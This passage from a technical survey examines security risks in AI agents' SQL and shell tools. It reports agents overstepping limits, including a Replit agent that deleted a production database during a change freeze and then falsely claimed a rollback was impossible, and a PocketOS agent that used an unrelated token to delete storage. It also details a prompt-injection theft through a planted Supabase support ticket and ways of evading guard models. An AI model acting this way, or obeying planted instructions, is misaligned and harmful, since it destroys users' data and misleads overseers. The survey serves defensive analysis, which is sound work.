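| ToFu | 273 working servers | breaches of any of 74 checks | a direct call, then review by hand | 253 flaws, in 43% of servers |
| BlueRock | over 7,000 servers | one SSRF pattern | a match with the pattern | 36.7% of servers |
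| LLMSmith, early results | 51 applications | mainly code execution | a test of the application | 17 applications |
| Hildebrand | 19 SQL servers sold as read-only | flaws in that protection | an attack by hand | 18 servers |

Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP on their own 273 servers, which makes it possible to separate some of these effects. VIPER-MCP's agent confirmed 11 flaws, or one per 25 servers. Four of the 11 were in tools designed to run code. Without those four, the rate is one per 39 servers, still almost ten times as high as in the large scan.

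Much of that gap probably comes from the sample. Ananto and colleagues started from GitHub repositories with at least ten stars. They found tools in 1,404 of these, but only 273 servers started and completed a call. Sun and colleagues divided their flaw count by every repository they scanned, though they acknowledge that some servers depend on outside services that weren't available during the scan. A server that doesn't run can't yield a confirmed flaw, but it still counts in the total. If only a fifth of the 39,884 worked, the rate would be one flaw per 75 working servers. Sun and colleagues also counted only previously unreported flaws.

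The standard of proof matters about as much. VIPER-MCP's static pass raised alerts for 48 of the 273 servers, and its agent confirmed 11 of those. Ananto and colleagues called the tools directly and verified 74 flaws of the three kinds that VIPER-MCP covers, though one server often had several. The server for the content manager Directus had an SSRF flaw that VIPER-MCP's static pass also detected, but the agent then called the tool with a harmless public address, so VIPER-MCP didn't confirm the flaw. A maintainer should still repair it, because another prompt or model might produce a different address.

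Other scanners gave different results for the same 273 servers. CodeQL, a general code scanner, flagged 95, Cisco's scanner flagged 46, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119 when asked to review each tool. In total, 206 servers were flagged by at least one of the methods, but often for different reasons. Many of CodeQL's alerts were about issues such as sensitive values in logs. Some of Cisco's rules match words in a tool's name or description, so a tool that sends email can trigger an alert even if its code has no errors.

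BlueRock's figure of 36.7% is hard to reconcile with the seven SSRF flaws that Ananto and colleagues verified, even allowing for the ones they missed. At that rate, about 100 of their 273 servers would have had one. A pattern match may include servers where a later check stops the request, or where the operator's internal network has nothing worth reaching. CloudTweaks warns that the figure applies to one pattern in one collection of servers and isn't an industry-wide rate.

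Manual audits start from products that are likely to have the flaw. Every server Hildebrand attacked passes SQL to a database, and its developers promise to block some of it. Most MCP servers come with no such promise, and many have no interpreter to protect. In the larger collection that Ananto and colleagues examined, about a third of the repositories contained code that starts other programs, and about 60% contained code that makes network requests. A repository without one of these kinds of code can't have the corresponding flaw (command injection or SSRF) in its usual form, so it lowers that flaw's average rate in any broad scan.

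The hand audits are therefore more relevant than VIPER-MCP's low figure of one in 376 to someone choosing a server that runs SQL or shell commands, because that figure covers a great many servers that do neither.

It also leaves out tools meant to run commands, which Sun and colleagues exclude by definition, but the rerun suggests that their software doesn't always identify these tools. One of the four confirmed "exploits" in such tools was in `applescript_execute`, which runs any program in AppleScript, a language for controlling a Mac. Ananto and colleagues called the same tool more than 2,000 times and got no alert, because running code is its documented purpose, but an attacker could do the same things with the tool whether or not it is flagged.

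## Harm without a coding mistake: demonstrations and incidents

Supabase, which provides PostgreSQL databases, publishes an MCP server with a tool that runs SQL. Like `applescript_execute`, the tool works as described, so a scan for unintended flaws finds nothing. In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a stranger could still use it to copy secrets out of a database by filing a support ticket.

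### The support ticket

The demonstration concerns an imaginary company that keeps its customer-support system on Supabase. Customers write in through a public form, support staff answer them, and a developer looks after the system with the help of Cursor. The same database has a table called `integration_tokens`, which holds secrets that neither customers nor support staff should see. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a blog post from a company that sells access controls for agents, sets out who could do what:

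| Who | Database role | What the role permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | creating their own tickets and messages |
| Support staff | a support role | reading and answering tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | any SQL on any table |

Row-level security restricts what customers can do. With this PostgreSQL feature, the database decides row by row what an account may see or change. An administrator turns it on for a table and attaches a rule, such as:

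```
CREATE POLICY own_tickets ON tickets
    USING (customer_id = current_customer());
```

Here `current_customer()` stands for a function that returns the logged-in customer's number. If a query from a customer's account selects every ticket, PostgreSQL checks the condition against each row and returns only that customer's tickets. The `list_my_orders` handler adds the same kind of condition to its own query, but row-level security works inside the database, so it also applies to SQL that a model wrote.

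It doesn't apply to every account, though. Supabase exempts `service_role` by design and warns developers never to expose its key to customers. The developer's agent connected with this role, and the attack went as follows:

1. The attacker files a ticket. Its text includes instructions, addressed to Cursor's assistant, to read the token table and post the contents in the same ticket.
2. The developer asks Cursor to show the latest ticket.
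3. The agent looks up the structure of the database and fetches the ticket's messages, so the attacker's text reaches the model.
4. The model writes two more SQL statements. One reads every row of the token table, and the other adds those rows to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker reloads the ticket and reads the tokens.

Each component worked as designed. The form accepted a message, the tool ran SQL, and the database allowed everything `service_role` may do. As with Hardy's compiler, the attacker had no permission to reach the secrets but could influence a program that had it.

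A single worked example can't show how often such an attack succeeds. In the planted-record experiments on models from 2025 and 2026, the success rate ranged from zero to about 50%, depending on the model and setting.

### Three conditions for theft

Simon Willison, a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had described this kind of attack shortly before. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

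- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker can influence
- a way to send data out

An agent usually gets all three when its user connects several MCP servers. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison points out that Supabase's server provided all three by itself. It could read the tokens, read the tickets, and write to a table the attacker could see.

The list is useful because removing any one condition prevents the theft. Willison had collected dozens of similar attacks on products such as Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and ChatGPT, and the vendors had usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data left. Supabase's read-only mode blocks that route through its own server, because the agent can no longer insert the tokens into a ticket.

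But the condition applies to the whole agent, and other tools can also send data out. Willison counts any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or gives the user a link to click. A coding agent often has a shell too, so all three conditions may still hold even if its database tool is read-only.

The three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker can destroy or falsify data if the model has a tool that can write and reads text the attacker has planted, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out. On the job-market site, for example, a planted record was enough to change a victim's email address.

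### Supabase's reply

In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (16 September 2025), Supabase accepted that anyone who connects an agent to a live production database without further safeguards risks leaking data. The company attributed this risk to how language models interact with tools, not to a flaw specific to MCP, and said that no customer had reported a leak through its server.

Supabase also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it said remains "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. Willison had written that `service_role` bypasses row-level security. Both statements can be true because PostgreSQL enforces its rules and the rules exempt that role, so a company's tokens could leak even with row-level security enforced.

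Supabase's reply described safeguards it had already tried. It had wrapped query results in a warning telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. It had also tried using language models to detect dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough."

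Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. It tells developers to use a development database, a separate copy for testing, or data with the personal details removed. It also recommends approving each tool call by hand, switching off tools the agent doesn't need, and logging every query. It warns that people tire of approving calls, and that the harmful part of a call may be off the screen.

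Many of Supabase's customers don't follow the main advice. According to the post itself, people who build software by prompting an AI usually have no separate test environment and develop on the production database. The default settings matter more for them than the guidance. Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only configuration limited to one project, but Willison wanted the documentation to be much more explicit about prompt injection.

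Supabase listed several planned changes, including:

- a production mode that locks down riskier behaviour when a project holds real customer data
- access tokens with separate permissions for particular tools and data
- an MCP server that works through PostgREST, a web interface to PostgreSQL, and uses the customer's existing permissions and row-level security rules

The last of these is closest to the cause of the leak, because an agent that connects this way could work under the same rules as an ordinary user.

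### Databases deleted without an attacker

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to mislead it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent deleted the production database anyway, wiping records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. The agent then wrote that a rollback was impossible. This was false, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), and Replit's rollback restored the data.

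The agent could still change the live database during the freeze, so the freeze depended on the model following an instruction.

Two later cases involved tools that manage servers and storage. In February 2026, a coding agent moving DataTalks.Club's infrastructure ran a command that deletes everything listed in a record of the project's cloud resources. The record was out of date, and the command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a snapshot held internally.

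In April 2026 an agent working for the software company PocketOS hit a problem with its login details during a task on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file, and the token allowed far more than the task required. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, hosted by Railway, that held the production database and the backups stored with it. Railway had other backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to PocketOS's founder, Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026).

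In the earlier formula for a tool's reach, c stood for the handler's credentials. The PocketOS case shows that if an agent can read files and send requests, c also includes every password and token in those files. A developer who checks only the account they gave the agent will underestimate what it can do.

Crane argued that a destructive operation should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out a deletion. The delay doesn't depend on anyone noticing the mistake beforehand, so it would also help against an attacker or a careless employee.

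Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three cases the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents damaging or exposing files, some of them deliberate exploits. Deletion accounted for 39% of the reports, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 23% described a total loss and another 17% a partial one. People probably report permanent losses more often than ones they can undo, so these loss rates may be too high for accidents in general.

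The accidents have continued. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* covered a September 2026 case in which the agent mishandled links between folders. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

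Reports like these can't show how often agents make such mistakes, because nobody counts the tasks that go well. Kaya and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which six small models worked on test databases, with hazards in the tasks that the prompt didn't mention. In one task, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free some space. When agents used the databases' default accounts, protected rows were permanently lost in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

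These rates come from models far smaller than the leading ones, on tasks designed to go wrong, so they don't estimate the risk in ordinary use. The experiment is also relevant to the false statement in the Replit case. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent left no usable report, usually because it reached its turn limit before writing one. An operator should therefore check the database itself after a mistake.

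### Attacks on record

Pedro and colleagues write in *Words Become SQL* that public reports of attackers deleting a company's database through a model that writes SQL "remain rare". They suggest this is because companies disclose little and such systems are still fairly new. As evidence of danger, they cite three catalogued flaws in popular frameworks, which show that an attack is possible but not that one has happened.

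In December 2025, Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a Claude-based agent to sort the bug reports that people filed on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) compares this to "giving every GitHub user shell access".

The agent had limited permissions and could not change Cline's code. But it shared a cache of temporary files with the job that published new releases, so commands run by the agent could affect that job and expose its publishing credentials. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when the company replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

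On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data. The harm was small, but someone with the same access could have distributed malicious code.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the bug-sorting agent to get the credentials. That caution is reasonable, because Cline's account explains how an attacker could have obtained the token but does not trace each step of the actual theft. Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of the project. Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

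The largest count that separates attacks from accidents and demonstrations comes from Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 events made public since 2022. The two right-hand columns combine figures from their paper for the most relevant group, in which a generative AI system itself took the action:

| How the event came to light | All records | With real harm | Generative AI acted | With real harm |
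|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |

Most of what the public knows about agents taking harmful actions therefore comes from demonstrations of what could happen. The wording of such work can mislead. A paper on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot through a crafted email, calls it a "real-world" exploit, but Kumar and colleagues count it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

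Even so, 44 harmful attacks are too many to call attacks involving agents rare in general. Kumar and colleagues could not tell from their sources which tools an agent had, so the number of attacks that went through a SQL or shell tool is unknown. Their attack categories also include malicious software components and ordinary software flaws. They warn against treating any of the counts as failure rates, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

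Google searched for instructions planted for AI systems in an archive that collects two to three billion public web pages a month, using its Gemini model to sort the suspicious passages and people to review the results. Most of the planted instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were meant to steal data, and some told the reader's agent to delete every file on the machine. Google thought the deletion example was unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

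The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how large it was to begin with. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers these results and similar findings from the security company Forcepoint. Its title goes further than Google's evidence, which shows that people plant instructions but not that agents carry them out. The scan also covered only public pages, so it could not have found a message like the one in General Analysis's demonstration, which would be in a company's private support tickets.

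## Tests of checks, permissions and isolation around an open-ended tool

Developers have a good reason to keep open-ended tools despite these attacks. An analyst may ask for a comparison nobody has asked for before, and `run_query` can probably produce it straight away. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows through agents, objects to designs that limit an agent to predefined queries, because developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. A coding agent depends on its shell even more, since every project has its own build and test commands.

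A developer who keeps an open-ended tool has to add safeguards. Some work only if a model detects an attack or follows a rule, while others work regardless of what the model writes.

### LangShield's four defences

After attacking the job-market site, Pedro and colleagues built LangShield, which contains four defences. It adds code to LangChain's cycle before the prompt goes to the model, after the model writes a query, and after the database returns the results.

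Query checking parses the model's SQL and lets only SELECT statements through.

Query rewriting changes the SQL so that it covers only the data the user may see. Suppose user number 5 asks for everyone's email address, and the model writes:

```
SELECT email FROM users
```

LangShield replaces the table with a nested query:

```
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
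```

The inner query returns only user 5's record, so the outer query can return only one address. The application supplies the number 5, so a user who convinces the model that they are someone else still gets the same result. The developer lists the sensitive tables in a configuration file, with a condition for each. LangShield does not protect any table the developer forgets to list.

Data preloading puts the user's own record into the prompt in advance, so the model can answer questions about it without running a query. This suits small amounts of data, since a longer prompt costs more and takes longer to process.

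The last defence is a second model, the guard, which has no access to the database. It checks the query results for planted instructions before the main model reads them, and LangShield stops the process if the guard finds any.

The table shows which of the seven attacks each defence stopped:

| Attack | Checking | Rewriting | Preloading | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | yes | – | – | – |
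| Change records | yes | – | – | – |
| Copy out the users table | – | yes | yes | – |
| Change data despite a rule against it | yes | – | – | – |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | – | yes | yes | – |
| Plant text that falsifies answers to other users | – | – | – | yes |
| Plant text that sets off a series of queries | yes | – | – | yes |

Together the four defences stopped every attack tested, but Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that they offer different levels of assurance. Preloading and rewriting have equally good results in the table, but rewriting applies to every query, while preloading only makes a query unnecessary and does nothing to limit one the model writes anyway.

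Checking is also independent of the prompt, but it is only as reliable as its parser and rule, as the failures of several read-only modes showed. Weak checks are still common in new projects. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about crime in Chicago. It rejects any statement containing one of five words, such as DELETE or DROP, then has PostgreSQL plan the query without running it. Planning catches a misspelt column, and the agent returns the error to the model to retry. But a SELECT that calls a harmful function could pass both steps. For a database of crime records and place names, the check may be adequate if the account has few permissions.

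On average, checking took only 0.7 milliseconds and rewriting took 1.87. The guard model was far slower. Pedro and colleagues cut the total time by 56% by running a small classifier first and calling the guard model only when the classifier found nothing. They report a resulting average of 0.43 seconds per result, which a chatbot user would hardly notice.

### How well the guard detected attacks

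Pedro and colleagues tested three versions of the guard on 60 planted prompts that their hired analysts had written. The versions differed in what the guard model received and whether it had to write down its reasoning before answering:

| Version of the guard | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Query results only | 55% | 98% |
| User's question and query results | 88% | 95% |
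| Question, results and written reasoning | 100% | 93% |

The changes that helped GPT-3.5 so much did not help GPT-4, whose result fell from 98% to 93%, a difference of only three prompts. Rebuff, a general-purpose detector of prompt injection, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4.

The researchers chose the third version with GPT-3.5 and tested it on a larger set of 1,120 prompts, of which it detected 99.55%. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results. Both results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Many of the 1,120 prompts were a model's rewordings of the analysts' prompts, so the set covers fewer than 1,120 distinct ideas. GPT-4 wrote the harmless results, which may be tidier than real records. Even if they were typical, zero false alarms in 150 results is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

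The bigger problem is that the analysts wrote their prompts while attacking applications that had no guard. If P is the set of test prompts and D is the set of all texts that the guard detects, the test measures

```
detection rate = |P ∩ D| / |P|
```

This is the share of P that lies inside D. An attacker has no reason to stay within P. They can keep trying new wordings until one falls outside D, then reuse it. The guard missed five of the 1,120 prompts, and an attacker who found one of those five would hardly need the others. The guard model also reads the planted text, so an attacker can write text aimed at the guard, which Pedro and colleagues list among the guard's limitations.

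*VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, evaluated a detector that checked every tool result for injected instructions. Despite the detector, a simpler automated attack succeeded 5.2% of the time, and VeriGrey's own attack, which uses feedback from the agent to improve its prompts, succeeded 21.6% of the time. Testing with only the simpler attack would have underestimated the risk by a factor of four. When nobody was attacking, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 85.0% to 50.4%, probably because of false alarms.

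The same caution applies to perfect scores. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) started with 649 attacks that all worked on an undefended agent. Forcing data into a fixed format left 14.18% of them working. Splitting the work between two agents, so that the second received only summaries of what the first had read, left two attacks, or 0.31%. With both defences, none worked. The separation seems to account for most of the reduction, and it is a sensible design. But the attackers had no chance to adapt to it, and the two attacks that survived the split show that a summary can pass an instruction to the second agent.

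### Warnings in tool descriptions

A different approach is to make the model more careful about what it sends to a tool. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe SpellSmith, which does this by rewriting the tool's description. Their case for it is that code repairs are slow and sometimes incomplete. They collected 53 flaws in MCP servers and found that repairs took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Four of the 41 repairs they examined left the flaw exploitable. The repair of markdownify-mcp, the server that fetched any web address, also drew a complaint that its new check was minimal and easy to bypass.

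Few tools give a model any security guidance. Among 1,856 tools on 100 popular servers, only 7% had a description that mentioned a security restriction.

SpellSmith works in three steps and leaves the server's code alone:

1. It examines the tool's name, description and parameters, and estimates which arguments could carry hostile text and what kind of flaw they might trigger.
2. It adds a warning to the description, with instructions about which requests to refuse and what to check before a call.
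3. When the model proposes a call, SpellSmith asks it to reconsider whether the call fits the user's request and the tool's purpose.

Shi and colleagues tested this with 792 malicious prompts, all on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | Without the third step | With the third step |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
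| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

With every measure enabled, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. Most of the improvement comes from asking the model to reconsider, which works well even with the original description.

Oddly, the third row shows that a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general warning that was true. This suggests that a detailed warning makes the model more cautious overall, whether or not it describes the actual danger. This could also make the model refuse legitimate calls, but Shi and colleagues report no results for ordinary requests, so we don't know how often that would happen.

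SpellSmith works only if the model follows its warnings. A warning is text in the prompt, like the rules that failed on the job-market site, and the handler will still run a harmful argument if the model sends one. The benchmark's attackers used a fixed list of ten known strategies for getting around a model's restrictions and did not adapt them to the warnings. SpellSmith also doesn't stop callers who can reach a server without going through a model. A company that can't change a server's code can use SpellSmith while waiting for a repair, but the server still needs the repair.

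### What database permissions enforce

Pedro and colleagues recommend restricting the database account's permissions but did not test this, because an administrator sets those permissions in the database, while LangShield works inside LangChain. Their comparison therefore leaves out what is probably the strongest defence for a SQL tool.

Fei and Yang use a simple rule to decide which questions a model should refuse, and a database can apply the same kind of rule to the SQL it receives:

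```
run q only if Perm(q) ⊆ Π_r
```

Perm(q) is the set of tables, columns and operations that query q needs, and Π_r is the set that role r is allowed to use. The model isn't a term here or in the formula for a tool's reach. If the role has no permission to delete from `orders`, the database refuses every deletion from that table.

An administrator can also grant access to a view instead of a whole table. Suppose the shop's agent needs to know the status of orders but not where they are going:

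```
CREATE VIEW order_status AS
    SELECT order_id, placed_on, status FROM orders;

GRANT SELECT ON order_status TO shop_agent;
```

If `shop_agent` has no permission on `orders` itself, it can't read the addresses or the delivery notes. Leaving out the notes also keeps the agent from reading any instructions customers plant in them.

Row rules, such as the ticket policy in the Supabase example, serve much the same purpose as LangShield's rewriting. But the database applies them itself, so the protection doesn't depend on a separate parser finding every mention of a table.

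| Restriction | What the database refuses | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | changes to the tables | everything the account can read |
| View instead of a table | columns and rows outside the view | everything in the view |
| Row rules for each user | other users' rows | the user's own rows, and everything for exempt accounts |

On the job-market site, a read-only account should have stopped the four attacks that changed or deleted data, and row-level access rules should have stopped the two that read other users' details. Neither would have stopped the planted job posting, because the chatbot has to read postings to do its job. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes treating this as a data-flow problem, with a policy that keeps unsanitised data out of the prompt. That policy acts at the right point, but someone still has to decide how to sanitise a job description without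 losing its meaning.

Even with restricted permissions, an agent can be tricked into repeating any secret it can read, so Pedro and colleagues advise keeping sensitive information in separate tables or databases that the agent can't reach. An administrator also has to check which functions the account may call, since some databases let a function run with its owner's permissions.

Hiding the names of forbidden tables from the model is a weaker measure. Fei and Yang describe systems that show a model only the part of the database open to the user's role. The database will still run a query on a hidden table if the account has permission and the model guesses or learns the table's name.

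An attacker or a careless model can also slow the database for everyone with a permitted query, such as a SELECT that combines several large tables. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a model for security work, describes sensible limits. Its agent investigates incidents with read-only SQL and may run six queries per investigation, each lasting up to five seconds and returning up to 50 rows, for a total of at most 300 rows. The time limit protects the database, and the row limit slows down anyone copying out data. The handler should enforce such limits itself where possible, because in Datadog's demonstration even a restricted account could change the time limit on its own connection.

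That demonstration also matters for row rules, which depend on the user's identity. Many applications use one database account for all their users and identify each user through a setting on the connection. If the model's SQL can change that setting, an attacker can get another user's rows without breaking the rule. A separate database login for each user avoids this, as does any arrangement in which the SQL can't change the user's identity.

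### Sandboxes for shell tools

A shell has no equivalent of a SELECT-only account, so developers often try to filter commands by their text. The security company Adversa AI examined 11 agents and found such filters unreliable in 10 of them (reported in SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents*, 2026).

A sandbox restricts what a command can reach instead of checking its text. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the sandbox in its coding agent, Claude Code. Commands can read and write in the current project folder but can't change files outside it. Their network requests must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards them only to approved domains. The operating system enforces both limits on commands and any programs they start.

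Anthropic argues that neither limits on network access nor limits on file changes work without the other. If commands could reach any address, a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys. An agent able to change any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox, and then use the network freely.

Credentials need separate treatment, as the PocketOS case showed. The web version of Claude Code keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the sandbox. To upload code, the agent sends a proxy a request containing a credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks that the upload goes to the permitted branch, attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A planted instruction could still make the agent upload bad code to that branch, but could not make it reveal the token.

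Programs also pass credentials through environment variables, which are named values that a new process normally inherits. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell designed for agents, clears them and runs each command in its own sandbox, which contains only permitted folders. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Google's Gemini CLI removes only variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN or SECRET, or whose values look like GitHub tokens. This is a denylist, so a password stored under an unusual name could get through.

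The same study shows that users can't assume a coding agent has a sandbox. Claude Code's was optional, and Pi, another agent, had none built in, though its developers explained why and offered extensions. Speed is a poor reason to go without one, since the Linux sandbox described in *Sandlock* (2026) adds about five milliseconds when a command starts. It also needs no administrator rights.

A badly configured sandbox can give false confidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave models live internet access from test environments the company believed were sealed, and that the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got past network isolation through an internal package service that the sandbox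 let them use. Any service a sandbox can contact is therefore part of its boundary and needs to be secured as carefully as the sandbox itself.

A good way to catch such mistakes is to test the sandbox before an agent starts, as *Permission Denied* (2026) does when evaluating coding agents under strict security policies. Some of its probes try forbidden operations directly, and others try to get around the restrictions, for example by starting another program. A third group confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the system discards the sandbox and builds a new one. The probes can detect only the problems their developers thought of, but an open internet connection is easy to test for.

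An agent can still do harm inside a correctly configured sandbox. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can leak the data it can read, and that an agent with write access to a project can damage the code. An approved domain may host pages for many people, including the attacker. Some files in the project folder also affect what other programs later do outside the sandbox. *Harness Engineering* describes an agent that keeps certain folders read-only inside a project it can otherwise change. One of these is `.git`, which holds the project's history and settings.

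Sandboxes do little to secure a SQL tool, because the harm happens in the database, which the handler must be able to reach. They could stop a query from using a shell on the database server to send data to an unapproved address, but they can't block harmful UPDATE statements without also blocking legitimate ones.

### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask the user before they run a command, but people quickly get used to approving. Users accept 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing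 of their own at risk, so a careful engineer working on a live system would probably do better. Users also reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, which suggests that people pay more attention when the questions are fewer and more important. A sandbox limits the harm that commands can do, so fewer of them need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%.

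Anthropic ran the study to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company therefore had an interest in the result, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The check is a model, like LangShield's guard, but it judges the agent's proposed action instead of looking for planted text. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Text that an attacker plants in a file therefore doesn't reach the check directly, so the attacker has to get the agent to propose a harmful action that looks like something the user wanted.

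In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as approved by the user. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, later attacked the check and shared successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve it. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. This test is more informative than one on old prompts because Apollo designed its attacks to find the check's weaknesses and kept some of them secret for the second round. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

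## What narrow tools prevent and what they cost

A narrow tool runs only what its developer wrote in advance, which rules out most attacks but also some useful work.

### How developers narrow a tool

MCP Toolbox for Databases, the Google software that had the redirect flaw, offers both kinds of database tool. Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* (2026) recommends ready-made tools such as `execute_sql` for programmers exploring a database during development, and custom tools for agents in production. The manual's *Tools* page calls it "highly dangerous" to let a model run arbitrary queries in production.

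A custom tool is a short piece of configuration. This one, adapted from Google's examples, lists a traveller's own flights:

```
name: my_flights
type: postgres-sql
source: bookings-db
description: Lists the user's flights with one airline.
statement: |
  SELECT flight_number, departs FROM flights
  WHERE user_id = $1 AND airline = $2
  LIMIT 10
parameters:
  - name: user_id
    type: string
    description: Filled in from the login
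    authServices:
      - name: my-google-auth
        field: sub
  - name: airline
    type: string
    description: Two-letter airline code
    allowedValues: ["CY", "DL"]
```

Toolbox runs the SQL as a prepared statement, so the model's value can only fill the `$2` slot, and Toolbox rejects any airline that isn't on the list. Numeric parameters can have a minimum and a maximum. The model can't supply `user_id`, because Toolbox reads it from the request's login token. Toolbox does this through configuration, rather than in code as `list_my_orders` did.

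Toolbox handles table and column names with "template parameters", which paste text into the statement before the database prepares it. Google's *postgres-sql* warns that they make SQL injection easier, and Google advises restricting them to a list of allowed values. Without that list, the tool is open-ended again, although it still looks like a custom tool.

Even with properly bound values, a query can return more than the developer expected. One of Google's examples finds hotels whose name contains whatever text the model supplies, with no limit on the number of rows. An empty string matches every name. That is harmless for hotels, but the same pattern used on a customer table would return the whole table in one call. A minimum length for the search text and a row limit would prevent this.

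Predefined queries are rigid, so a developer may prefer to let the model combine typed filters, which the handler turns into SQL:

```
COLUMNS   = {"month": "order_month", "country": "country", "total": "total_pence"}
OPERATORS = {"is": "=", "under": "<", "over": ">"}

def count_orders(filters):
    clauses, values = ["TRUE"], []
    for f in at_most(2, filters):
        clauses.append(COLUMNS[f["field"]] + " " + OPERATORS[f["op"]] + " %s")
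        values.append(checked(f["field"], f["value"]))
    return db.query(
        "SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE " + " AND ".join(clauses), values)
```

This serves the same purpose as the "advanced filters" in OWASP's example, but no text from the model enters the statement. The model's words only select fragments that the developer wrote, and an unknown field name causes an error. Three fields and three operators give nine possible conditions, so with at most two conditions the statement can take 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 forms, all of which a developer can generate and test. But the tool can't find customers who ordered in March and not in April, because that requires a subquery.

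The equivalent for a shell is a set of fixed operations with separate arguments. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a coding agent with several such operations. Its `grep_text` tool takes a search pattern, a folder and a file filter, and `edit_file` takes a path, the old text and the new text. Before either tool touches a file, other code resolves the path, following any links, and rejects it if it leads outside the project.

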